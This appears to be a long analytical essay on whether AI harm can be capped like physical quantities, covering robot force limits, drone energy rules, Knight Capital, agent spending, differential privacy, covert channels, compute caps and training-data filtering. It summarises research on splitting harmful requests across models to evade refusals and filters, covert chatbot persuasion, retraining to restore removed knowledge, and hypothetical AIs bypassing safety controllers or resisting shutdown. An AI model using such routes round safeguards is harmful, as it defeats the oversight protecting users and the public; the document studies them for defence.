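Most of these robots could exceed the limits without their controllers' restrictions. DGUV says the limits are normally adjustable settings, except in miniature robots with an inherently safe design. The safety functions that enforce the settings must reach performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Even so, 10,000 robots running continuously could have up to 88 such failures a year, though a failure causes injury only if someone is in the way.

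Performance levels address faults but not deliberate changes to the settings. The 2025 standard calls for checksums that reveal altered settings, and for an assessment of cyber threats. An AI system that plans the robot's movements could still defeat the cap if it had the safety controller's password, so the AI system and the safety controller need to be separate.

The new standard also defines Class I robots, which rely much less on their controllers. A Class I robot has an arm of at most 10 kilograms that, even without its safety functions, can exert no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. If all 10 kilograms moved at full speed, the arm would carry only 0.31 joules, and 50 newtons is below every force limit in DGUV's table. Hartmann and colleagues report that the standard accepts a lower performance level, b, for such robots. However, an arm limited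 to 50 newtons can lift only about 5 kilograms.

Stronger robots can use an "energy tank", a running account kept in software. Every joule the controller puts into the arm comes out of the account, and when the account is empty the controller can't push any more. Zanella and colleagues describe its use with a controller trained by trial and error, whose movements would be hard to predict. The starting balance sets the cap, which is useless if it is too high. Some designs also limit power, because the arm can jerk dangerously if it releases even a permitted amount of energy all at once. Because the tank is software, the learning system must not be able to rewrite it.

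A robot is sometimes safer when it can use more force. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use the example of a humanoid robot in a care home, which needs both a force limit and reliable control software. If such a robot is helping a frail person out of a chair, it may have to support several hundred newtons, and a limit that made it let go could cause a fall. It is simpler to account for forces that add up. If two arms each press on the same spot with 140 newtons, they exert 280 newtons together, so the installer has to divide the limit between them.

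### Drones and the 80-joule limit

The European Union's drone rules (2025) cap impact energy directly. A drone in class C1 must transmit less than 80 joules to a human head if it hits one at terminal velocity, the speed at which air resistance balances a falling object's weight. That is 50 times the energy at the robots' chest limit. The drone limit is presumably higher because a worker may bump into a robot every day, while very few people will ever be hit by a drone.

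The energy limit is optional. A manufacturer can keep the drone under 900 grams instead, but that doesn't guarantee the same protection. At the class's top level speed of 19 metres per second, a drone of almost 900 grams has about 160 joules of kinetic energy. It would transmit less than 80 joules only if at least half of that energy went into bending or breaking the drone, or stayed with it as it bounced off.

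The main strength of this cap is enforcement, because it depends on the drone's mass and materials, which no flight software can change. But if terminal velocity means the speed of an unpowered fall, an AI pilot that dived under power could hit someone harder than the limit allows for. The rule also applies to each drone separately, so it doesn't limit the combined harm if two drones hit the same person.

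The limit doesn't cover injuries from propellers, which the regulation addresses in another clause, or collisions with crewed aircraft. EASA (2023), the EU's aviation safety agency, notes that the energy of such a collision depends on the relative speed of the two aircraft. If a 900-gram drone at full speed hits a light aircraft flying towards it at 70 metres per second, the impact energy is about 3,600 joules.

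### Knight Capital's unenforced limit

In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010), which applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through them. These brokers must have controls designed to block orders that would push the total for a customer or for the whole firm past a preset credit or capital limit.

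The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a failure at a broker without such controls. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function still present on the eighth server. That function could no longer detect when an order had been filled, because Knight had moved the counting step in 2005 without retesting the function.

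On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending new orders for each one. After 45 minutes, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million. Knight later settled with the SEC for $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

The unwanted positions built up in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to anything that could stop orders. At an average of about $2.5 million a second, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. If an automatic control had stopped the orders at $2 million and Knight had lost the same 7 per cent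 of its position, the loss would have been about $140,000.

Losses can exceed even an enforced limit on positions. Someone who buys $2 million of shares can lose at most $2 million, but a short seller has to buy the shares back at whatever they cost later. A limit can also block trades that reduce risk. A firm with $1.9 million of oil shares might want to sell short $500,000 of similar shares as a hedge, but a $2 million limit on the sum of the two would prevent it.

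The total must also include orders that the firm has sent but the market has not yet filled. The limits on Knight's trading groups left these orders out. Suppose an account with a $2 million limit holds $1.5 million, and the firm sends ten orders of $400,000 for it before any is filled. Each order alone would fit within the limit, but together they could bring the account to $5.5 million.

### Spending limits for AI agents

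A company can apply the same idea to an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) by giving it a prepaid card with $500 on it. The card issuer refuses any payment above the remaining balance, whether the agent misread a price, believed a fraudster or was trying to steal. If the company only tells the agent to spend no more than $500, the limit is procedural and works only if the agent follows it.

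Delay weakens a spending limit, as it did at Knight Capital. If an agent rents computing power at $50 a minute and the provider updates the bill once an hour, the agent could exceed its budget by $3,000 before anything stopped it. Budgets also add up, so 20 agents with $500 each can spend $10,000. An agent that can create more agents with their own payment cards has no fixed limit on total spending.

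An agent with access to the company's email could also lose money without spending any from its card, by accepting a $50,000 contract or selling stock for a tenth of its value. Running out of money can do damage too, for example if the agent has paid for a traveller's outward flight but can't afford the one home.

### A budget for privacy

Differential privacy puts a number on one kind of harm done through information. It limits how much anyone can learn about an individual from statistics about a group, by adding random noise to each answer. A procedure $M$ has a privacy loss of at most $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) if

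$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D') \in S]$$

for every set of possible answers $S$ and every two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, that person's record has no effect on the answers.

Suppose a hospital answers two questions: how many of its patients have diabetes, and how many of those are under 50. It allows a loss of 0.5 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second. One patient can change either count by at most one, and the usual method then adds noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$, which is 2 patients for the first answer and about 3 for the second. Because the noise in the two answers is independent, their probabilities multiply:

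$$e^{0.5} \times e^{0.3} = e^{0.8} \approx 2.2$$

The total loss is therefore 0.8. If an insurer thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a particular patient had diabetes, the first answer could raise that estimate to at most 15 per cent, and both answers together could raise it to at most 20 per cent.

*Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the limit on total privacy loss to a monetary budget that the designer divides among the parts of a system. Without this limit, someone could ask the first question 100 times and average the answers, which would reduce the noise to about a tenth. The total privacy loss would then be 50, which is too high to protect anyone.

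Differential privacy has the best rule for addition of any case here, because the rule is a mathematical theorem. Its threshold is much weaker, since nobody can test volunteers to find the privacy loss $\varepsilon$ at which harm begins, and the designer has to choose a value. NIST, the US standards agency, says that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used the method successfully, but that a lack of standards makes it harder to adopt. The agency's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help readers judge claims such as a vendor's promise that nobody can be re-identified.

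If an AI system can reach the hospital's records only through this procedure, it can't exceed the budget however cleverly it words its questions. But a stolen copy of the records would bypass the budget, and so would statistics about the same patients from another organisation that keeps its own count.

Limiting the flow of data can also make AI models harder to steal, because the numbers that make up a trained model take up so much space, as Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explained in 2025.

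### One channel, whatever the AI intends

| Cap | Route | Threshold | Direction | Enforcement | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot force and pressure | Misses burns | Partly measured | Fails when the robot supports someone | Usually settings; the arm itself in Class I | Forces on one spot add |
| Drone impact energy | Misses propellers and aircraft | 80 J, or a mass limit instead | Mostly holds, though light drones are harder to steady in wind | Mass and materials | Counts each drone separately |
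| Trading positions | Misses some losses on short sales | Set by what the firm can afford | Fails for hedges | An automatic block on orders | Positions plus unfilled orders |
| Agent spending | Misses contracts and bad sales | Set by the owner | Fails if money runs out halfway | The card issuer | Budgets add across agents |
| Privacy loss | Misses stolen records | Chosen by the designer | Holds | The software that guards the data | Losses add |

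If the cap is reliably enforced, it holds regardless of the AI system's goals. A Class I arm presses with no more than 50 newtons, whether its program contains a bug or an AI system is trying to crush someone's hand.

The AI system's goals matter again wherever the cap still allows some way to do harm. A bug would cause that harm only by chance, but an AI system that wanted to do harm could search for a way. For example, pressing a computer key takes about half a newton, so even a very weak robot arm could type the wrong dose into a patient's record.

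## Why harm done through information has no quantity to cap

If a weak robot arm types the wrong dose into a patient's record, the harm comes from a nurse or an infusion pump later acting on the number, not from the half newton of force on the key. Limiting how much the arm types can't prevent this, because a fatal dose may take no more keystrokes than a safe one. Much of the harm that AI systems could do through information arises in the same way, which is a reason to doubt that limiting the amount of information could cap it.

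### The argument, premise by premise

1. A cap on a quantity limits a harm only if every route to the harm has to carry that quantity, and if a small enough amount of it can do only a little harm.
2. Information does harm mainly as a trigger. It releases energy, money or human effort that is already in the world.
3. The size of a trigger does not determine the size of what it releases.
4. A limit on the amount of information therefore does not limit the harm.

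The first premise can hold without strict proportionality. The reach of a blast grows only with the cube root of the exploding mass, but a smaller inventory still produces a smaller blast.

The second premise has exceptions because some harm depends on volume. A larger flood of requests does more damage to a website, so a limit on requests per second helps. A thief needs nearly all of a trained AI model's parameters to steal it. The argument applies where the harm depends on what a message leads its recipient to do.

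Information theory does supply a measure of amount. A message that had probability $p$ of arriving carries

$$I = \log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

bits. The answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question is one bit, whether the question is "Did it rain?" or "Do we attack?" The formula measures how unexpected a message was and takes no account of what follows from it.

### Mayer's essay on release

In 1842, the German physician Julius Robert Mayer based an early statement of the conservation of energy on the principle that a cause equals its effect. When motion turns into heat, for example, the heat gained matches the motion lost. In 1876 he wrote a short essay on *Auslösung* (release or triggering), about causes that don't match their effects in this way. Gerhard Wagner discusses the essay in *Zyklos 2*, a German yearbook on the history of sociology (Endreß, Lichtblau and Moebius, 2015).

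Mayer's main example was a spark in a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen. Energy is still conserved, because the energy of the explosion was already in the gas. But Mayer saw no quantitative relation between the spark and the explosion, and noted that such causes are usually vanishingly small compared with their effects. A spark of 17 microjoules can ignite hydrogen in air. A cubic metre of air containing 21 per cent hydrogen then releases about 2 megajoules, more than 100 billion times the energy of the spark. The same spark in ten cubic metres would release ten times as much.

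Mayer extended the idea to living things, in which the will triggers muscle movement through the nerves, and to crimes such as arson and rolling boulders onto railway lines. He added that if anyone could blow up the Earth like a vessel full of dynamite, there would always be enough people ready to do it. The danger would then depend far more on how many people could reach the trigger than on the trigger's size.

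He went too far in concluding that release could not be treated mathematically, since engineers later measured how strong a spark each gas needs to ignite. But their measurements show only whether the gas will ignite, and the size of the explosion still depends on how much gas there is.

### Does every cause pass something on?

A cap might still be possible if every cause had to transfer some measurable quantity to its effect. The philosopher Phil Dowe (2000), building on work by Wesley Salmon, developed a theory of this kind based on conserved quantities such as energy, momentum and electric charge, whose total in a closed system never changes. In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, Dowe describes a causal process as the path through space and time of an object that possesses a conserved quantity, and a causal interaction as a meeting of two such paths where the objects exchange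 some of that quantity. A thrown rock breaks a window because it carries momentum to the glass and transfers some of it.

Messages satisfy this theory too. A one-sentence order spoken in a normal voice carries roughly 30 microjoules of sound energy, but limiting that energy would be pointless because the speaker could whisper the order or write it down. The theory requires an exchange of some quantity, but it doesn't require the amount to match the size of the effect.

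The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* describes a related objection from the philosopher James Woodward. When a billiard player chalks the white ball and sinks the black with it, an unbroken chain of physical processes connects the chalking to the sinking, but the chalk mark doesn't cause the black ball to sink. Finding a conserved quantity in a process therefore doesn't reveal which feature of the process matters. In a written message, for example, the relevant feature is the pattern of the ink rather than its mass.

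Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2000 that some causes pass nothing to their effects. In one of his examples, pulling a gun's trigger moves a catch that was holding back a spring, and the spring then drives the striker into the cartridge. The finger gives the bullet no energy and only removes an obstacle. A stolen password or a false all-clear that sends the guards home can work in the same way.

Dowe replies that such cases are not real causation and calls them "quasi-causation". He says one event prevents another if it interferes with a process that would otherwise have caused the other. Even holding someone's head under water is quasi-causation, because it keeps oxygen out. Drowning was also hard to fit into Haddon's energy account of injury, for the same reason.

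Dowe concedes that the distinction matters only in metaphysics. People can use a quasi-cause as a means to an end, cite it in an explanation and, arguably, bear moral responsibility for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schaffer replies that a relation with all these roles better deserves to be called causation. Engineers don't need to settle this dispute, because a limit on transferred energy would not cover the drowning or the gun's trigger on either view.

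According to the encyclopedia, economics and psychology also have nothing that resembles a conservation law. A rumour can reduce a company's value by a billion dollars without anybody paying anyone, so monetary value is not conserved, even though every payment leaves one account and enters another.

*Energetic, informational, and triggering causes* (1997) treats information transfer and triggering as separate kinds of causal connection. Copying a hospital's records, for example, transfers information, but most of the possible harm depends on what somebody then does with it.

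### Why engineers can cap a spark

A spark is also a trigger, and intrinsic safety caps its energy. This works because a spark too weak to ignite the surrounding gas is harmless, however much gas there is. The third premise alone therefore doesn't rule out a cap on information.

Capping energy works for sparks because gases have stable ignition thresholds. Hydrogen in air needs about the same spark energy to ignite at any refinery in any year, so a laboratory can measure the figure and everyone else can use it. The threshold is slightly imprecise, but a safety factor covers that. Weak sparks also don't add up if the gas has time to cool between them. Information can accumulate over any interval, so someone who learns half a password today and the other half tomorrow has the whole password.

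Software has no such stability. On 25 January 2003, a program called Slammer spread across the internet by exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. Each server it infected began sending copies to random addresses. Within about ten minutes it had infected most of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 of them. The traffic put cash machines out of service and delayed flights.

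The same 376 bytes did nothing to a server that had the fix Microsoft had released six months earlier. The threshold depended on the state of each machine, and nobody had a reason to measure it until someone discovered the flaw.

Slammer exploited software that copied part of an incoming message into a fixed space in memory without checking that it would fit. A length limit on that field would have stopped Slammer, but only a programmer who knew about the problem could have put the limit in the right place. This kind of protection works only against faults that have already been identified.

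Engineers can design for the most sensitive recipient of energy when they certify a circuit for hydrogen, because a circuit too weak to ignite hydrogen can still run a pressure transmitter. The same approach does not work for information, because the most sensitive recipient, such as an accomplice waiting for a signal, responds to a single bit. An AI system limited to less than that could not answer any question.

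People can build a limit into a recipient they design. For example, an infusion pump can be built to reject any rate setting above a fixed maximum. This limits what a message can make the recipient release without restricting the message itself.

### Cryptographic methods that two companies withheld

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Their discovery gave some people the knowledge to get at things that others had locked away, without changing any wire, lock or computer.

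The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not try to work out how many pages would be safe to release, and it is hard to see how they could have, because a single sentence might be enough to put an expert on the right track.

They are also changing what an attacker could gain. Both support a faster move to newer standards based on different mathematics, and they now plan to make their own move in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Once a system has moved, the secret method will no longer open its new messages, though it might still open old ones that somebody recorded.

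Even the news that weaknesses existed had effects. Nobody published a method, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public, but *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

### Does a larger dose persuade more?

Persuasion is a useful test because researchers can measure both the dose and the effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited registered voters in three American states to use a purpose-built chatbot. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified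 chatbot over the same period, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

| | Covert argument over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
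| 95 per cent confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Part of the gap arose because four in ten people in the covert group had no conversation that mentioned the policy. The rest had about three to five such conversations, which comes to very roughly 170 to 250 words, about as many as in the open conversation. For them, Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so the number of words is evidently a poor guide to the size of the effect.

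Within the covert group, people with more exposure didn't shift their opinions more either. The third whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for persuasion had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest openings.

The two treatments differed in several ways besides dose, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. One was open and the other hidden, and the open conversation also kept to one subject, delivered its argument in one sitting and came just before the final questions. An earlier trial on the same platform suggests that openness was not decisive. Paid participants discussed social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to favour it, and their opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income. Three weeks later, a shift of 0.101 remained. The topic and questions were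 different, so this only hints that attention matters more than openness.

The results give some support for limiting how often a chatbot may raise politics, since a few passing mentions moved people very little on average. But such a limit would not cap the consequences. A shift of one percentage point would reverse the result of an election at 50.3 to 49.7 but not one at 60 to 40. Velez and colleagues warn that effects of this size could matter in a close race.

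### Copying and rediscovery

If a company divides ten tonnes of chlorine equally between two sites, each has five, but when someone sends a file to two people, all three have the whole file. Information is like the bacteria discussed earlier, whose final number depends little on how many there were at the start.

The number of machines infected by the Slammer worm at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. At that pace, one infected machine would become 75,000 after about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes. The real spread slowed as the copies clogged the networks. A limit on how many new addresses each server could contact per second would have slowed it further, but only on the servers with such a limit.

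A cap on what leaves an AI system applies only to the first copy. After that, nobody can reliably count the copies or be sure of recovering them all.

A secret can also spread without being copied if someone else works it out. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies do this research, so they stand to benefit from this view. Still, two laboratories made such discoveries separately, and if their findings overlap, the overlap is direct evidence that others could repeat them.

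### Harmless pieces that combine

Engineers can connect separately certified instruments because currents and capacitances follow simple rules of addition, but the information in separate messages does not. Suppose a safe's four-digit code is 4711. Someone picks a random number, 8302, and gives it to one person, then gives 6409 to another. Either number alone is compatible with all 10,000 possible codes, so it provides zero bits of information about the right one. The two numbers add up to 14711, whose last four digits are the code, so anyone who has both has all 13.3 bits of information in the code.

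AI systems can contribute pieces in a similar way. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) split harmful tasks into parts. A capable model that refuses harmful requests handled the difficult but innocent parts, while a weaker model that doesn't refuse them handled the easy but malicious ones. Together the models produced hacking scripts, insecure code and manipulative posts at much higher rates than either did alone, so testing each model separately would have missed the danger.

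One model can also supply all the pieces. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, had a small attacking model break a forbidden question into innocent-looking ones, put them to a larger model and assemble the answers. They used multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, and scored the leak as

$$L = p_1 \log\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability the attacker assigned to the correct answer beforehand, and $p_1$ the probability afterwards. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10 to 90 per cent scores 1.98. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

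Glukhov and colleagues compared this method with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a model into answering a question it should refuse. With one attacking model, average leakage in biology was 0.95 when the question was split and 0.43 with the jailbreak. In chemistry the scores were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that chance could explain. Splitting also set off the safety filters less often. In biology it did so 0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. The models were small by today's standards, but the weakness does not depend on their size, because a filter that judges one answer at a time will let through a series of answers that are each harmless on their own.

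### Limits on the rate of leaks

Computer security has an old example of a limit on the amount of information, the limit on covert channels. A covert channel sends information through something that nobody meant for communication. A program with access to secrets might keep a disk busy or idle in a pattern that a second program can time. Designers could rarely close every such channel, so they tried to make them slow. In the 1980s, the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, treated a covert channel above 100 bits per second as fast and one below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings.

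| What leaks | Size | Time at 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 bit | 1 second |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | About 4 minutes |
| A program as long as Slammer | 376 bytes | 50 minutes |
| A large document | 1 megabyte | 93 days |
| A large AI model | 1 terabyte | About 250,000 years |

Limiting the rate of a covert channel gives excellent protection against bulk theft but almost no protection for an encryption key, which might open every document on the machine. The limit also slows legitimate work, because designers impose it by adding random delays or by stopping programs from sharing equipment.

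The same limit of one bit per second would be far more disruptive if it applied to a chatbot's ordinary answers. English text carries about one bit per letter by a common estimate, so a 200-word answer of 1,000 letters would take about 17 minutes, and an attacker could still extract the key.

### Limits on harmful content

Glukhov and colleagues propose limiting only the harmful part of the information. Their condition, "information censorship", caps how much an attacker can expect to learn about forbidden answers from a limited number of questions. A system can meet it by randomly returning a blank, with a probability that depends on the worst leak an answer could cause. They prove that any such defence must also make the system less useful to honest users.

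In a simplified example, an answer would leak 1 unit and the limit is 0.2. The system must then return a blank at least 80 per cent of the time, even to a student who wants the same fact for an exam. If it applies the limit to each request separately, an attacker who asks ten times has an 89 per cent chance of getting the answer at least once. To keep the expected leak within 0.2 over all ten requests, the system could answer each one only 2 per cent of the time.

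This bound resembles a privacy budget, but a privacy budget protects a defined set of records. With this bound, somebody has to decide in advance which answers are forbidden and estimate how much an attacker already knows, so it again depends on a list of forbidden answers. It also covers only the questions that one system can attribute to one attacker, who may use a second account or take the remaining questions to another company's model.

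## Proposed caps on AI computing power, knowledge and autonomy

Limiting how much information an AI system puts out does little to limit harm, so some researchers propose limits on the system itself. They would cap the computing power that goes into it, remove dangerous knowledge from its training text, or restrict its freedom to act. Of the three, computing power is most like a physical quantity because it comes from chips that inspectors can count.

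### "Inherently safe design" in early machine learning

The idea of applying inherently safe design to machine learning is about ten years old. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied four engineering safety strategies to machine learning: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. Later that year, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, illustrated inherently safe design with the example of not filling an airship with hydrogen.

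In machine learning, Varshney and Alemzadeh's main concern was that a model might encounter cases unlike those it was trained on. They suggested using models that people can read and leaving out any input that doesn't cause the outcome. One well-known medical model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true in the data only because hospitals gave those patients intensive care. A doctor who can read the model's rules can delete that one before it leads a hospital to send asthma patients home. Varshney and Alemzadeh warned that an explanation produced afterwards for an unreadable model doesn't offer the same assurance, because it isn't the rule the model uses.

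Both measures make errors less likely but don't limit how much harm an error can do. Of chemical engineers' four strategies for inherently safer design, they are closest to simplifying. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adopted the same four strategies but described inherently safe AI as still far off, and focused on detecting errors and making models more robust.

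### Thresholds and caps on training

Two laws use the number of arithmetic operations needed to train an AI model to decide which models need special attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses $10^{26}$ and includes later fine-tuning in the count. Both laws impose duties on companies that train models above these thresholds, but neither limits the size of a model.

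Two other proposals would impose real caps. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre first posted in 2023 and since expanded, proposes limits on training and running AI systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing the treaty.

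| Source | Number of operations | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ in training | The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| SB 53 | $10^{26}$ in training | The developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents |
| MIRI draft treaty, lower limit | $10^{22}$ in training | Training needs approval and monitoring |
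| MIRI draft treaty, upper limit | $10^{24}$ in training | Prohibited |
| Aguirre | $10^{27}$ in training, or $10^{20}$ a second in use | Prohibited |

The two proposed training caps differ by a factor of 1,000. Nobody has measured how much training makes an AI system dangerous, whereas engineers could measure how strong a spark must be to ignite hydrogen. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore chose a low cap. Two models released in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, already exceeded that cap by factors of about four and five.

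### What a fixed cap allows after three years

A cap on operations also weakens with time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor $g$ each year, a training run of $C$ operations after $t$ years is worth

$$C_{\text{today}} = C \times g^{\,t}$$

operations by today's methods. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3 a year, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. After three years, a run at the treaty's cap of $10^{24}$ would be worth $27 \times 10^{24}$, nearly seven times the training of DeepSeek-R1.

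The study estimated that the computing needed for a given ability halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, the computing needed would fall about 6-fold at the slow end of that range and about 150-fold at the fast end.

| Halving time | Improvement per year | What a cap of $10^{24}$ is worth after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | $6 \times 10^{24}$ |
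| 8 months | 2.8 times | $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ |

Progress can also come in jumps. The same study attributes a 7.2-fold improvement to the transformer alone, the design behind current language models. That equals nearly two years of progress at the usual pace.

Defenders of caps reply that governments can lower them, as Aguirre proposes. To offset a 27-fold improvement, the treaty's cap would have to fall to about $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations. But a lower cap is harder to enforce because it takes fewer chips to reach it. The treaty would allow groups of up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the original cap but only about ten weeks to reach the lowered one. The number of chips allowed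 outside monitored facilities would also have to shrink, and eventually inspectors would have to look for ordinary home computers.

Scher and colleagues conclude that the treaty must also restrict research on more efficient methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and propose monitoring them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. This may be feasible, but it loses much of the appeal of a physical cap. A limit on chlorine inventory doesn't require monitoring chemists, because the toxicity of a tonne of chlorine doesn't change from year to year.

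### Computing power and the other conditions for a cap

A training cap also does not limit the computing that a finished model uses. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5 per cent when it used about 172 times as much computing per puzzle. A training cap would have treated both results alike. The MIRI draft deals with this by stopping training before any model can do catastrophic harm when it runs. If such a model already exists, Scher and colleagues say, governments must also control its use, which would require more invasive measures.

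Aguirre's limit on operations per second would let one system use about 100,000 H100s, assuming a nominal $10^{15}$ operations a second per chip. But a company could run ten systems that each stay within the limit and have them work together, so inspectors would need a rule for when several systems count as one.

Adding up training runs is difficult for a similar reason. Operations can be summed across chips, but a developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers and pass on some of the larger model's ability using relatively little computing. A count that covers only the small model's training omits most of the computing that produced that ability.

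Using more computing power is also sometimes safer, for example when researchers use it to test a model or to fix software flaws before attackers find them. The treaty makes exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

A cap on computing power most resembles a limit on physical inventory in how it can be enforced. AI chips are expensive, come from few suppliers, and use so much electricity that large numbers of them are hard to hide. But the draft treaty keeps the chips and controls how their owners use them, which would at first require inspectors to have continuous physical access. A country that expelled the inspectors could quickly start a prohibited training run. Decommissioning the chips and the factories that supply them would be the equivalent of minimising a plant's inventory, and Scher and colleagues note that it might lengthen the delay before such a run to a decade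 or more. They chose the weaker measure to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

The case for the weaker measure therefore depends on the time it gives governments. A cap that loses two-thirds of its force every year can still be worthwhile if they use the first few years well, but it needs constant upkeep.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Kletz's maxim that what you don't have can't leak also suggests removing dangerous material from a model's training data. A model trained without text on making pathogens should produce little useful information about it, even for someone who gets past its refusals.

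In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering documents about biological threats out of the training data keeps a model from learning about them. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their filter flagged documents containing terms associated with biological threats, and a classifier then judged which of these to remove. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about biological threats and did no worse than unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

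O'Brien and colleagues also ran a harder test, retraining the filtered models to try to restore the missing knowledge. Anyone can retrain a model whose parameters are public, and doing so usually removes its refusals quickly. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biological-threat text, more than ten times as much as the earlier defences in the comparison. But those 300 million tokens are only about 1/1,800 of the original training text, so a well-funded attacker could do much more retraining.

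Another, much easier way around the filter was to supply the missing information in the prompt, as a web search might, because the filtered models could use it. A second defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, helped against this, but not when the attacker also retrained the model. Like removing chlorine from a plant, removing knowledge from a model therefore works best when what was removed is hard to get from elsewhere.

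Later results vary. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a filter lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, removing a third of the model's advantage over the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Rathi and Radford got a much larger effect in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their largest models, reaching a given level of medical ability took about 7,000 times as much computation as it would have without the filter. If efficiency tripled every year, making up that difference would take about eight years. Their models were small by current standards, but the effect grew with size.

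Partial removal gives a weaker guarantee for knowledge than for chemicals. Removing 99 per cent of a plant's chlorine cuts the largest possible release by 99 per cent, but if a filter removes 99 per cent of 100,000 dangerous documents, the remaining 1,000 may contain everything an attacker needs.

Filtering also requires someone to list the dangerous subjects beforehand, and it can't remove knowledge that nobody has yet written down. During testing, models found the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026. A filter could have removed cryptography textbooks, but that would also have made the models useless for improving cryptography.

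### Systems that answer but do not act

Restricting autonomy resembles substitution or moderation, since the designer replaces a system that pursues goals with one that only answers questions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose such a design, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would develop theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Developers would train it to describe the world accurately, not to please people or achieve results. If it had no goals, it would have no reason to deceive its users or resist being switched off.

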